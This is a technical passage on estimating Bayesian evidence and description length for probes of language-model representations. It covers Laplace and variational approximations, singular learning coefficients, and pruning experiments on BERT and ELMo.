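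In practice, training usually stops near the peak, not on it. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) centres the Gaussian on whatever weights training produced and describes this as common practice. The formula then omits any remaining slope at those weights.

### Tuning the weight decay by its gradient

The estimate is a smooth function of $\delta$, so a researcher can adjust the weight decay to raise it. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, do this while the network trains:

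1. Train for one or more epochs with the current weight decay.
2. Compute the curvature at the current weights, in one full pass over the training data.
3. Combine the fit, the prior and the curvature into the log evidence.
4. Take gradient steps on the weight-decay strength of each layer, and on any other continuous setting, such as the temperature of the softmax.
5. Return to the first step. When training ends, compare architectures by their final evidence.

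MacKay's original procedure retrained the network after updating these settings, which would be too slow for large networks.

If one treats the $\kappa_i$ as fixed, the gradient with respect to a single $\delta$ vanishes when

$$\delta\,\lVert\hat{w}\rVert^2 = \sum_i \frac{\kappa_i}{\kappa_i + \delta}$$

Each term on the right is close to one if the labels determine that direction and close to zero if the prior does. MacKay interpreted the sum as the number of weights that the data determine well.

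In the one-weight example, the least-squares estimate was $z = 3$ standard errors from zero. The evidence is highest when $nt^2 = z^2 - 1$, where $t$ is the prior's width, so tuning reduces $t$ from 1 to 0.28. The net gain from including the weight then rises from 2.15 to 2.90 nats. If the estimate lies within one standard error of zero, the best width is zero, and tuning fixes the weight at zero.

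Using the labels to set the prior is a form of empirical Bayes, and it can overfit the evidence. It also returns a single best value for each setting and ignores the uncertainty about it. *Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2026) also integrates over the prior width and the noise level, using a second Gaussian around their best values. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (2026) keeps the Laplace approximation for the inner integral and samples the settings.

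### Making the curvature affordable

The Hessian is the hardest part of the Laplace approximation to compute. For the MLP with 512 inputs, 64 hidden units and three classes, it is a 32,960 × 32,960 matrix with about 1.1 billion entries. It can also have negative eigenvalues if training has not quite reached a peak of the posterior, and the fitted function then has no finite integral.

The generalised Gauss-Newton approximation removes the second problem by treating the network's outputs as linear in its weights near $\hat{w}$:

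$$H \approx \sum_n J_n^\top \Lambda_n J_n + \delta I$$

The matrix $J_n$ contains the derivatives of the class scores for example $n$ with respect to every weight. The matrix $\Lambda_n$ is the curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to those scores, and it is close to zero when the probe's prediction is confident. The resulting matrix has no negative eigenvalues. For a linear probe, whose scores are linear in the weights, it equals the exact Hessian.

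Kronecker factoring reduces the size. It ignores curvature between layers and approximates each layer's own block as the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For the MLP above, the four small matrices have about 270,000 entries in all, some 4,000 times fewer than the full Hessian. The eigenvalues of a block are the products of the eigenvalues $q_i$ and $r_j$ of its two factors, so

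$$\log\det H \approx \sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\log\!\left(q_i^{(l)} r_j^{(l)} + \delta_l\right)$$

where $l$ runs over the layers. Changing the weight decay only changes the constant $\delta_l$. After computing the eigenvalues once, Immer, Bauer and colleagues could therefore take a hundred gradient steps cheaply. In one image-classification experiment the whole procedure about doubled the training time.

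The crudest version keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix and so ignores correlations between weights. MacKay had suspected that diagonal approximations were "no good", but Immer, Bauer and colleagues found that they often selected good models. The approximation still affects the size of the estimate. The determinant of a positive definite matrix never exceeds the product of its diagonal entries, so keeping only the diagonal of the same curvature matrix can overstate the penalty but not understate it.

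One of their results shows how much the choice of curvature approximation can matter. For an MLP trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the log evidence per training image was −0.158 nats with Kronecker factors and −0.553 nats with a diagonal matrix built from squared gradients. Over 60,000 images, the difference is about 24,000 nats, though some of it arises because the two versions also tuned and trained the network differently. Both versions still ranked a convolutional network above the MLP, so a crude curvature approximation may be good enough for ranking models even if it estimates codelength poorly.

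Immer, Bauer and colleagues tested such rankings on about 40 image classifiers per data set. The rank correlation between evidence and test accuracy was 0.97 on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs and 0.69 on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. In a smaller test that more closely resembled probing, they trained one network with 50 hidden units on 265 labelled points, first with weak regularisation and then with tuned weight decay. The weakly regularised version fitted the training points almost perfectly but classified 86 per cent of test points correctly. The tuned version reached 89 per cent and had the higher evidence.

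Laplace evidence does not always predict generalisation. On the smallest of eight regression problems, networks tuned by evidence did worse than networks tuned by cross-validation. Lotfi and colleagues found architectures for which evidence and generalisation were negatively correlated, and they advise against using Laplace evidence for architecture search in modern deep learning.

### Evidence scores for 28 tasks

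Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied this procedure to representations from BERT and its contemporaries, all several generations old. Their token-level tasks were to predict part of speech, tense, number and case in English, Arabic, Turkish, Marathi, German and Chinese. In the arc-level task, the probe predicted the grammatical relation between two connected words from their vectors. The four sentence-level tasks, all in English, included predicting whether one sentence follows from another and whether the answer to a question is yes or no.

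For the word tasks, they compared four representations. Two came from trained models, multilingual BERT and fastText. A third, which they call word identity, gave each word in the vocabulary its own fixed random vector. The last gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, so it contained no information. For the sentence tasks, they replaced word identity and multilingual BERT with BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and T5, and averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a passage.

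The probe for each representation was selected from a linear probe and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 tanh units. Each candidate was trained for 500 epochs, with 100 updates to the weight decay after each epoch, a separate weight decay for each group of weights and biases, and Kronecker-factored curvature. The representation's score was the highest log evidence any candidate reached, divided by the number of labels. The paper presents the lack of a separate complexity metric as an advantage over Pareto probing, although the prior partly serves the same purpose.

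The fresh random vectors never had higher evidence than a trained representation. Their best probe was always linear, presumably because it only had to predict the most common class and a hidden layer would only add complexity. Word identity did better than the random vectors because a probe can learn a recurring word's usual label.

These baselines are easier to beat than the untrained network that Hewitt and Liang probed, which retained a good deal of useful information. The 28-task study did not include such a network, so it does not show how well evidence distinguishes an untrained network from a trained one.

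For every other representation, the best probe on the token and arc tasks usually had at least one hidden layer, even though the evidence penalizes the extra weights. This suggests that researchers who use only linear probes for simplicity often choose a probe that balances fit and complexity less well than an MLP would.

On two of the sentence tasks, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and RTE (textual entailment), a linear probe was best for every representation, but the evidence was not much higher than for random vectors. Immer and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens destroyed most of the relevant information, and that the probes largely learned to predict the majority class. If so, we can infer little from the preference for linear probes on these tasks about how the models represent entailment or answers to questions.

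The comparison of representations had no single winner:

| Tasks | Representation with the higher evidence |
|---|---|
| Tense | fastText |
| Case | BERT, except in Turkish |
| All token tasks in Turkish | fastText |
| Grammatical relations | BERT, in every language |
| Sentence tasks | T5, though often by a small margin |

Immer and colleagues attribute the Turkish result to the language's structure. Turkish builds words by adding one suffix after another, and fastText composes its vectors from fragments of words, so the relevant suffix is easy to find.

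This changes how to interpret the negative information gain that Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reported for Turkish part-of-speech tags. As an estimate of mutual information, the negative figure could only be an error. But evidence also reflects how quickly a probe learns, so fastText can legitimately score higher than BERT on this measure, even if BERT's vectors contain at least as much information.

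The study reports the total evidence and the depth of the winning probe, but not the size of the penalty. The results therefore show only roughly how complex a probe had to be, as a number of hidden layers from zero to two.

### Linear probes with most weights switched off

Immer and colleagues also varied the weight decay of a linear probe that predicted German parts of speech from BERT representations. With weak weight decay, the gap between training and test cross-entropy grew and the evidence fell, so a linear probe can be too complex for its task.

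This led them to conjecture that the best probe is sometimes a linear one with many of its weights set to zero. To test this, they gave each weight of an English part-of-speech probe its own weight decay strength and tuned all the strengths using the evidence, a method called automatic relevance determination. For each representation, the tuned strengths fell into two groups, one moderate and the other so strong that the weights were effectively zero. Probes on random vectors had stronger weight decay overall than probes on trained representations.

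The one-weight calculation explains why two groups appear: the tuning switches off any weight whose estimate lies within one standard error of zero. This suggests that the number of weights that remain is a finer measure of complexity than the number of layers.

That count calls for caution. For this experiment, Immer and colleagues used diagonal curvature, which ignores correlations between weights, and the activations in a representation are often correlated. If two activations are nearly identical, a probe could use either or both, so the surviving weights may not show which activations carry the information. The method also tunes as many settings as weights, all on the same labels.

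### Evidence for shapes in larger language models

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, apply evidence to GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B while these models do two-digit addition and multiplication. Their method avoids the Laplace approximation by reversing the direction of the probe. A probe usually predicts a property from activations. Theirs predicts activations, or more precisely their coordinates within a small subspace, from the value of a concept such as the units digit of the answer:

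$$z = W^\top \phi(v) + \epsilon$$

Here $v$ is the concept's value and $\phi$ places it on a candidate shape. For a circle with a period of ten, $\phi(v)$ is the cosine and sine of $2\pi v/10$, so 9 lies next to 0. The matrix $W$ positions the shape in the subspace and has a Gaussian prior. Because the model is linear in $W$ and the noise is Gaussian, the evidence has a closed form even though the shape is curved.

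Kumar and colleagues compared six shapes with a baseline, a cubic polynomial in $v$, and accepted a shape only if its log evidence was at least 5 nats higher than the baseline's. A difference of 5 nats means the activations are about 150 times as probable under the shape as under the baseline. For the strictest grade, the same shape also had to have the highest evidence at three different widths of the prior. In the 338 cases where one shape clearly had the highest evidence, it was always either a torus, built from two circles with different periods, or a ribbon, a helix that widens or narrows as the value increases.

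This is a sound way to compare curved structures of different complexity, and the 28-task study lacked the check on the prior's width. However, the evidence is exact only for fixed noise levels and periods, and Kumar and colleagues first estimated these from the same activations. They corrected for uncertainty about the period in the strictest comparisons.

### One peak among many

The posterior of an MLP probe rarely looks like a single Gaussian. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a one-weight model. The data come from a Gaussian with mean $\sin(w)$ and variance 1, and the prior on $w$ is uniform between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. The posterior repeats every $2\pi$ within this range because the sine does.

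Increasing the prior's width $\alpha$ tenfold reduces its density tenfold, but the prior then covers about ten times as many equally good peaks, so the true evidence stays roughly constant. The Laplace estimate includes only one peak, so it falls in proportion to $1/\alpha$, and its logarithm drops by 2.3 nats. A researcher who tuned $\alpha$ by this estimate would choose too narrow a prior.

In an MLP probe, some of the peaks that the Laplace approximation misses are exact copies of the one it fits. Swapping two hidden units leaves the predictions unchanged, as the previous section described, and so does reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit. A layer of 100 distinct tanh units therefore has $2^{100} \times 100!$ equivalent peaks, and the formula for one peak can understate the log evidence by up to 433 nats, or 0.04 nats per label for a data set of 10,000 labels.

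A linear probe does not have this problem because its cross-entropy is convex, so with a Gaussian prior the posterior has a single peak. Leaving out the copies puts MLPs at a disadvantage, yet they usually won on the word tasks in the 28-task study, so this particular error makes the preference for hidden layers more credible.

Peaks that correspond to different functions are harder to correct for, because nobody knows how many there are. The estimate can also be inaccurate for a single peak, because it depends only on the peak's height and curvature at one point, not on its shape further out.

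### Dependence on the parametrisation

The Laplace estimate of the evidence depends on how the weights are parameterized, although the evidence itself does not. For example, the integral of $w e^{-w}$ over all positive $w$ is exactly 1, but the Laplace approximation gives 0.92. After the substitution $u = \ln w$, the integral is still 1, but the approximation gives 0.96. The discrepancy is small for one weight, but such errors can accumulate over thousands.

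Lotfi and colleagues also object that the estimate heavily penalises models with many parameters, even when the functions they compute are simple. Whether it does depends on which curvature matrix the researcher uses. With a Gaussian prior and the full Gauss-Newton matrix, a direction in parameter space that does not affect the predictions has no likelihood curvature and adds no penalty. But Kronecker-factored and diagonal approximations can assign curvature to such directions and so penalise them.

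Suppose a prediction depends on two weights in different layers only through their product $ab$, with $a = b = 1$ at the peak, a prior precision of 1 and 10,000 labels with unit noise. Increasing $a$ while decreasing $b$ leaves the product almost unchanged, so the full matrix has one curved direction and gives a penalty of 4.95 nats. Dropping the curvature between layers makes both weights appear tightly constrained and raises the penalty to 9.21 nats. The practical version of the method can therefore penalize a probe for its number of parameters, which using the evidence was meant to avoid.

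BIC counts every weight, whatever its curvature. Rao (2026), in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, measured the resulting error in linear regressions with $d$ weights that affect the predictions through only $r$ independent combinations, as happens when a probe receives the same feature twice. The exact evidence has a leading penalty of $\tfrac{r}{2}\ln n$, while BIC's is $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln n$. With six weights, one independent combination and 400 examples, BIC's penalty is about 15 nats too large. The full Laplace formula is exact in this model because the posterior is Gaussian, so the error comes only from BIC's assumption that the curvature grows with $n$ in every direction, although Rao attributes it to Laplace and BIC together.

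### Singular posteriors and the learning coefficient

Networks with hidden layers have a deeper problem. As the previous section explained, the weights into a hidden unit have no effect when the weights out of it are zero. With tanh units, the weights out also have no effect when the weights in are zero, so the best settings for an unneeded unit form surfaces that cross. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains that the usual large-sample results assume an isolated best point at the bottom of a bowl. A model without one is singular, and its posterior does not become Gaussian no matter how many labels there are.

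Near zero, a tanh unit with incoming weight $b$ and outgoing weight $a$ contributes approximately $ab$ times its input. An unneeded unit therefore behaves like a product of two weights whose best value is zero. With standard Gaussian priors on both weights, $n = 10{,}000$ labels and a log likelihood of $-\tfrac{n}{2}a^2b^2$ relative to its maximum, one can compute the evidence exactly and compare the approximations:

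| Method | Penalty for the two weights, in nats |
|---|---|
| BIC | 9.21 |
| Exact integral | 3.15 |
| Laplace approximation at the peak | 0 |

BIC treats the pair as two separate weights, and the Laplace approximation errs in the opposite direction. At the peak, where both weights are zero, the likelihood has no curvature because $a^2b^2$ is flat to second order. The approximation therefore implies that the labels ruled nothing out, although they ruled out every combination in which both weights are large and left a cross-shaped posterior. So the Laplace estimate can err in either direction for an MLP, and a researcher cannot assume that it is conservative.

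The correct large-sample penalty depends on the volume of weights that fit almost as well as the best ones. Let $K(w)$ be the average extra loss per label, in nats, from using weights $w$ instead of the best ones. Weights with $K(w)$ below about $1/n$ add at most about one nat of loss over all $n$ labels, so the evidence is roughly the best achievable likelihood multiplied by the prior probability of the region containing these weights. For a regular model with $d$ weights, this region is a small ball whose volume shrinks as $n^{-d/2}$, which gives the familiar penalty of $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln n$.

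Levine uses $K = a^2b^2$ to show how a singular model differs. The region where $K$ is below $\varepsilon$ surrounds both axes, and its area is of order $\varepsilon^{1/2}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. For two regular weights it would be of order $\varepsilon$, which is far smaller. In general, the prior volume behaves as

$$v(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

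Setting $\varepsilon = 1/n$ and taking logarithms gives the penalty that the statistician Sumio Watanabe derived, $\lambda\ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n$ plus a bounded term. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ and multiplicity $m$ are those from the previous section, and $\lambda$ replaces half the number of weights. For the product of two weights, $\lambda$ is 1/2 and $m$ is 2, so the penalty is 2.39 nats plus a constant. The exact value is 3.15 nats.

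For MLPs of the size used in probing, the gap between $\lambda$ and $d/2$ can be very large. In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) derives an upper bound on $\lambda$ for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. Take a probe with 768 inputs, 100 tanh units and 10 outputs, and suppose a network with only 10 hidden units could have produced the labels. The probe has 77,800 weights, so $d/2$ is 38,900, while the bound on $\lambda$ is 4,340. Each of the 90 unneeded units adds at most 5 to the learning coefficient, although it adds 389 to $d/2$.

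Kurumadani assumes numerical outputs with Gaussian noise, but the figures still indicate the scale of the problem for a classifier. With 10,000 labels, a coefficient of 4,340 would imply a penalty of about 40,000 nats, whereas sending those labels without a probe takes at most 23,000 nats if there are ten classes. The true coefficient may be lower than the bound. More generally, the formula describes very large samples, and probing data sets may be too small for it to apply. The formula's bounded term, which large-sample theory ignores, can then matter as much as the rest.

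The coefficient also depends on the true relation between representations and labels, which the researcher does not know. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) distinguishes the global coefficient, which determines the evidence, from local ones that describe the neighbourhood of particular weights. The global coefficient is the smallest of the local ones, so an estimate made around one trained probe's weights can be too high.

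Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) approximates the log evidence without computing the coefficient $\lambda$. As *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics* (2026) explains, one samples weights from a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power $1/\ln n$, and averages their log likelihoods. This average already includes the penalty $\lambda\ln n$.

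## Variational posteriors and the description length of a probe

Unlike the Laplace approximation, variational training fits a distribution over the weights from the start, so the result also depends on the posterior's shape away from its peak. The training loss is a codelength for the labels, at least as long as the codelength from the exact evidence.

### A mean and a width for every weight

An ordinary probe has one number per weight. A variational probe has two, a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $s_i$, which together define the variational posterior $q(w)$. It is a mean-field posterior because each weight has its own independent Gaussian. A training step works as follows:

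1. For every weight, draw $\epsilon_i$ from a standard Gaussian and set $w_i = \mu_i + s_i\epsilon_i$.
2. Run the probe with these weights on a batch of representations and compute the cross-entropy.
3. Add the batch's share of the KL divergence from the prior.
4. Adjust the means and standard deviations by gradient descent.

Over the whole data set, the loss in nats is

$$L(q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\Big[\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid h_i, w)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

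and for a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\sigma$ the second term is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i \left[\ln\frac{\sigma}{s_i} + \frac{s_i^2 + \mu_i^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right]$$

Noise in the weights usually makes the predictions worse, so the first term pushes the widths down. The second term pushes them back up, because a narrow distribution is far from the prior. In the earlier one-weight example, the trade-off looks like this when the mean is at its best value of 0.297:

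| Width $s$ | Average fit, in nats | KL divergence | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.37 | 2.54 | 1.83 |
| 0.0995 | 4.00 | 1.86 | 2.15 |
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 1.17 | 1.33 |

The best width is that of the true posterior, and at that width the net gain equals the exact log evidence ratio. This holds only because the true posterior in this example is Gaussian.

Hinton and van Camp computed the expected error exactly instead of sampling, but their method only worked for networks with a single hidden layer and linear outputs. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* later introduced a stochastic version that works for most architectures.

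### Getting the bits back

Hinton and van Camp's bits-back argument explains why a noisy weight can take few bits to send, even though the sender seems to need two numbers for it instead of one. Suppose the sender and the receiver both have the representations and have agreed on the architecture, the prior and the training procedure, including its random seeds.

1. The sender trains the variational probe on the labels and obtains $q$.
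2. The sender takes some unrelated string of random bits and uses it to pick one precise set of weights from $q$.
3. The sender encodes these weights under the prior, each to a fine tolerance $t$, at a cost of $-\ln t - \ln p(w)$ nats per weight.
4. The sender encodes the labels using the probe with these weights.
5. The receiver decodes the weights and the labels, runs the same training procedure and obtains the same $q$.
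6. From $q$ and the chosen weights, the receiver works out the random bits that the sender used in step 2. They amount to $-\ln t - \ln q(w)$ nats per weight.

The receiver also recovers the unrelated string, so its length is subtracted from the number of bits used to send the weights. The tolerance cancels, and the expected net code length of the weights is the KL divergence. In the one-weight example with a tolerance of 0.001, sending the weight takes 11.4 bits on average and the receiver recovers 8.7. The difference, 2.7 bits, is the 1.86 nats in the table. A tolerance ten times finer would add 3.3 bits to both figures and leave the difference unchanged.

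Getting the bits back depends on step 5, which requires the labels. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) notes that this code length is achievable when the sender transmits both the weights and the training labels, but that it is unclear whether the weights alone could be sent in as few bits. The condition holds in probing, where the sender transmits the labels anyway, but the KL divergence should not be read as the size of a file containing the probe.

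The argument also assumes that the prior is fixed in advance. Hinton and van Camp let training adjust the prior's mean and variance, called the result "a funny kind of prior", and did not count the bits needed to send those two numbers. This omission is harmless for two numbers but would matter for a prior with a separate setting for each weight.

### How much longer than the exact code

Honkela and Valpola give the relation between the variational codelength and the evidence:

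$$L(q) = -\log p(\mathcal{D}) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\big)$$

The last term measures how far the variational posterior is from the true one, and it cannot be negative. In the table above, the net gain at a width of 0.2 is 0.82 nats below the best, and this gap equals the last term.

Every distribution $q$ therefore gives a valid code, and poor training can only lengthen it. This is an advantage over the Laplace approximation, which can overestimate or underestimate the evidence for an MLP. Comparisons between probes can still be wrong, though, because if the bound is looser for an MLP than for a linear probe, the MLP can have the higher evidence and still get the longer code.

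Some of the excess comes from treating the weights as independent. Suppose two weights of a linear probe have a Gaussian posterior with correlation $\rho$, as happens when two activations carry nearly the same information. The code length under the best mean-field posterior then exceeds the exact code length by $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$ nats, which is 1.96 nats for $\rho = 0.99$. In this Gaussian case, the mean-field bound equals the Laplace estimate that keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix.

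The cross-shaped posterior from the previous section is a better test of what happens in hidden layers. Its exact penalty was 3.15 nats, and the Laplace approximation gave zero. The best mean-field Gaussian gives 4.12 nats, of which 3.62 are KL divergence and the other 0.50 are lost fit. This estimate is about one nat too high, but unlike the Laplace estimate, it reflects the fact that the labels ruled out some parameter values.

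A variational posterior, like the Laplace approximation, normally fits one of the many equivalent peaks of an MLP's posterior and misses the others. Its estimate of the codelength is therefore too long, and the excess grows with the number of hidden units. Honkela and Valpola consider it an advantage to leave out the other peaks, because the exact evidence can be higher for a model merely because it has many symmetric copies, of which only one is used in practice. That is reasonable if the aim is to choose a model to use, rather than to estimate codelength.

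### Layers that prune their own hidden units

With a plain Gaussian prior, an unneeded hidden unit can become cheap, but nothing in the prior encourages whole units to disappear. Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, designed layers that do this. All the weights leaving one unit share a scale $z_i$:

$$w_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, z_i^2)$$

If $z_i$ is close to zero, every weight leaving unit $i$ is close to zero, and the researcher can delete the unit along with its incoming weights. The scale $z_i$ has its own prior, which concentrates near zero but has a heavy tail, so a few units can have large scales. Louizos and colleagues tried a log-uniform prior and a half-Cauchy prior. The log-uniform prior is improper, which complicates interpreting the loss as a codelength. The half-Cauchy prior produces a horseshoe distribution over the weights.

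In the log-uniform version, the variational posterior for each scale is a Gaussian whose variance is $\alpha_i$ times its squared mean. The KL divergence for the scale depends only on this relative noise $\alpha_i$. In Louizos and colleagues' approximation, the divergence is 2.9 nats for a scale with 10 per cent noise ($\alpha = 0.01$), 0.43 for one whose noise equals its mean ($\alpha = 1$), and 0.005 for one with $\alpha = 100$. If a unit contributes little to the predictions, training can reduce the loss by raising $\alpha$ until the noise is much larger than the unit's signal. The individual weights, measured relative to the scale, can then return to their prior without increasing the loss.

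After training, the researcher deletes every unit whose $\log\alpha$ exceeds a threshold. Louizos and colleagues set the threshold by eye and report that the units usually form two well-separated clusters. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, the log-uniform version cut layers of 784, 300 and 100 units to 278, 98 and 13, and raised the error from 1.6 to 1.8 per cent.

The method worked less smoothly on a deep image classifier. Training from random initial weights lowered accuracy by one to two points, so the experiment started from a network that was already trained. Restricting the standard deviations and phasing in the KL term gradually also helped. The final codelength is that of the distribution the optimiser found, which may not be the best in its family.

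### Part-of-speech tags against arbitrary labels

In 2020, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* used these layers in probes. Voita and Titov probed the three layers of ELMo on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task. Layer 0 contains the context-free word vectors, and layers 1 and 2 add context. The training set had 950,028 labelled words and 45 tags. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units each, a configuration that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity.

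Voita and Titov computed two codelengths for each case. The variational code is the loss described above, converted to bits. The online code trains ordinary probes on growing portions of the data and uses each one to encode the next portion. The last column of the table gives the surviving units of the variational probe, which started with 1,024 inputs and two layers of 1,000 units.

| Layer and labels | Accuracy, % | Variational code, kbits | Online code, kbits | Units left |
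|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, real | 93.7 | 163 | 173 | 406, 33, 49 |
| 0, control | 96.3 | 267 | 302 | 427, 214, 137 |
| 1, real | 97.5 | 85 | 96 | 664, 55, 35 |
| 1, control | 91.9 | 470 | 515 | 824, 272, 260 |
| 2, real | 97.3 | 103 | 115 | 750, 75, 41 |
| 2, control | 89.4 | 612 | 717 | 815, 308, 481 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real tags and the arbitrary control tags differ by less than six points, but the control tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control tags than on the real ones, so selectivity is negative, yet the control tags still take over 100 kbits more.

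The difference comes from how many units survive. At layer 1, the probe for real tags keeps about 40,000 of its roughly 2.07 million weights, while the probe for control tags keeps about 307,000. Even if all 85 kbits encoded the real-tag probe and none encoded its errors, each surviving weight would get only about two bits, so most of those weights must be very imprecise.

Each word's control tag is an independent random draw, so on average any code for the control labels must be at least as long as the entropy of one draw times the number of distinct words, whatever the representation. The gap between real and control labels is therefore partly due to the tasks rather than to ELMo. The differences between layers are more informative because this minimum is the same for all three. The control code lengthens from 267 kbits at layer 0 to 612 kbits at layer 2, which suggests that a word's identity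 becomes harder to extract as ELMo mixes in context.

Codelength also distinguishes between layers that accuracy does not. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one random seed (97.48 against 97.31 per cent) and less accurate with another (97.38 against 97.48 per cent), but the codelengths for the two layers stayed well apart across all five seeds.

### Ten probe sizes

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with one and two hidden layers and with widths of 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 units. The variational codelengths for the real tags barely moved:

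| ELMo layer | Real tags, kbits | Control tags, kbits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 159–163 | 254–336 |
| 1 | 82–85 | 468–648 |
| 2 | 99–103 | 611–875 |

At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of the ten settings and lower in the other two, so a researcher who relied on accuracy could have reached either conclusion by changing the width. Comparing the tasks by codelength led to the same conclusion in all ten settings.

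Pruning explains this stability fairly well. The real tags require only a few dozen hidden units, so when a probe starts with 1,000, pruning removes the rest with little effect on codelength. The control tags need hundreds, so their codelength grows when the probe has too few. At layer 1, the probe with one hidden layer needs 82 kbits for real tags at every width, but its codelength for control tags rises from 468 kbits with 1,000 units to 648 kbits with 50.

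All ten settings use the same type of prior, so the experiment tests whether this result is stable across architectures but not across types of prior. None of the ten is a linear probe either, so the experiment cannot show whether the first hidden layer shortens the variational code. The second hidden layer lengthens it from 82 to 85 kbits at layer 1 and a width of 1,000.

The two types of code agreed more closely than earlier work would suggest. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) found that variational codes compress image labels poorly. Voita and Titov suspect that the earlier variational method caused the poor compression, but they did not test this.

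### Trained and random layers

A control task changes the labels. In a second experiment, Voita and Titov kept the labels and replaced ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random orthonormal matrices. They used seven tasks and a probe that pools the vectors in a span of text and feeds them to a small MLP. The variational codelengths for layers 0 and 1, in kbits, were:

| Task | Layer 0 | Trained layer 1 | Random layer 1 |
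|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 483 | 209 | 273 |
| Constituents | 1,181 | 603 | 877 |
| Dependencies | 158 | 80 | 103 |
| Named entities | 40 | 27 | 34 |
| Semantic roles | 411 | 228 | 306 |
| Coreference | 57.4 | 50.3 | 54.5 |
| Relations | 11.5 | 8.0 | 9.7 |

The trained layer has the shorter code in every row. But random layers provide much of the improvement over layer 0, presumably because they let the probe use neighbouring words. For part of speech they save 210 kbits, which is 77 per cent of the 274 kbits the trained layer saves. For the other tasks the share ranges from 41 to 71 per cent. Voita and Titov describe the random model's gain from context as at most half the trained model's. They compare compression ratios, which support that claim better than bits saved do, but part of speech and dependencies are exceptions even by that measure.

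At layer 2, the variational and online codes give opposite rankings of the trained and random networks on coreference. The variational code takes 54.3 kbits for the random network and 56.8 for the trained one, while the online code takes 65 kbits for the random network and 55 for the trained one. A difference of a few per cent between two variational codes is evidently not safe to interpret, since each is only an upper bound.

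The pruned architectures are even less sensitive to the difference between trained and random layers. For part of speech, pruning leaves the probe with hidden layers of 42 and 172 units on the trained layer 1, and 50 and 228 on the random one. For semantic roles, it leaves 48 and 140 units on the trained layer, and 55 and 148 on the random one. Counting the surviving units distinguishes real labels from arbitrary ones very clearly, but it is a weak test of whether training put a property into the network.

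### When pruning goes too far

The number of surviving units measures complexity only if training removes the units that don't improve the predictions. Consider such a unit, with 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight. For simplicity, let the unit be linear, with uncorrelated inputs of mean square 1, standard Gaussian priors and 10,000 labels with unit noise. The best mean-field posterior concentrates the outgoing weight around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and leaves the incoming weights almost exactly at their prior. The total penalty is 6.9 nats. It would be about 460 nats if the posterior instead concentrated the 100 incoming weights around zero and left the outgoing weight at its prior.

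The exact evidence also gives a penalty of 6.9 nats, so pruning a useless unit is correct. The weights of useful units, however, are often correlated in the true posterior, and a mean-field posterior makes the penalty for correlated weights too large, as in the two-weight calculation. Pruning a useful unit removes this excess along with the penalty that the exact evidence would also give.

Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, found strong signs of this. They trained a network with 50 tanh units to predict Boston house prices from 506 examples, and training pruned 39 of the units. The network's predictions got worse even on its own training data as training went on, which indicates underfitting. They then simulated data from a 50-unit network with known weights and started the variational means at those weights. Training still pruned many of the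 units, though fewer as the number of examples rose from 5 to 100. With so little data, the correct posterior would be broad for most outgoing weights instead of concentrated at zero.

In Trippe and Turner's experiments on six small regression data sets, a more flexible variational posterior, a Gaussian with full covariance within each layer, mostly predicted worse than a Gaussian with independent weights. On data about the drag of yachts, for example, the mean log likelihood per test example was −2.26 nats with full covariance, −1.00 with independent weights, and −0.70 when the weights were independent and all had the same fixed noise. Part of the difference may come from the optimiser, because they could not use the same low-noise gradient method for the full-covariance version.

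This finding concerns prediction, not codelength. For the same prior, the full-covariance family contains the independent one, so its best codelength is at least as short, even if it predicts worse. A researcher who wants a tighter estimate of the evidence should therefore still prefer the richer family. Trippe and Turner's work does undermine the practice of inferring a probe's complexity from its pruned architecture. They suggest that overpruning may explain why Louizos and colleagues could compress networks so heavily.

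This criticism probably doesn't apply to Voita and Titov's main result. They had 950,028 labels where Trippe and Turner had hundreds, and the same procedure kept hundreds of units when fitting the control labels required them. The criticism is more likely to apply to their relation task, which had 6,851 training examples. The probe for that task kept only 10 to 18 units in each hidden layer, for both trained and random representations.

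### Missing uncertainty between clusters

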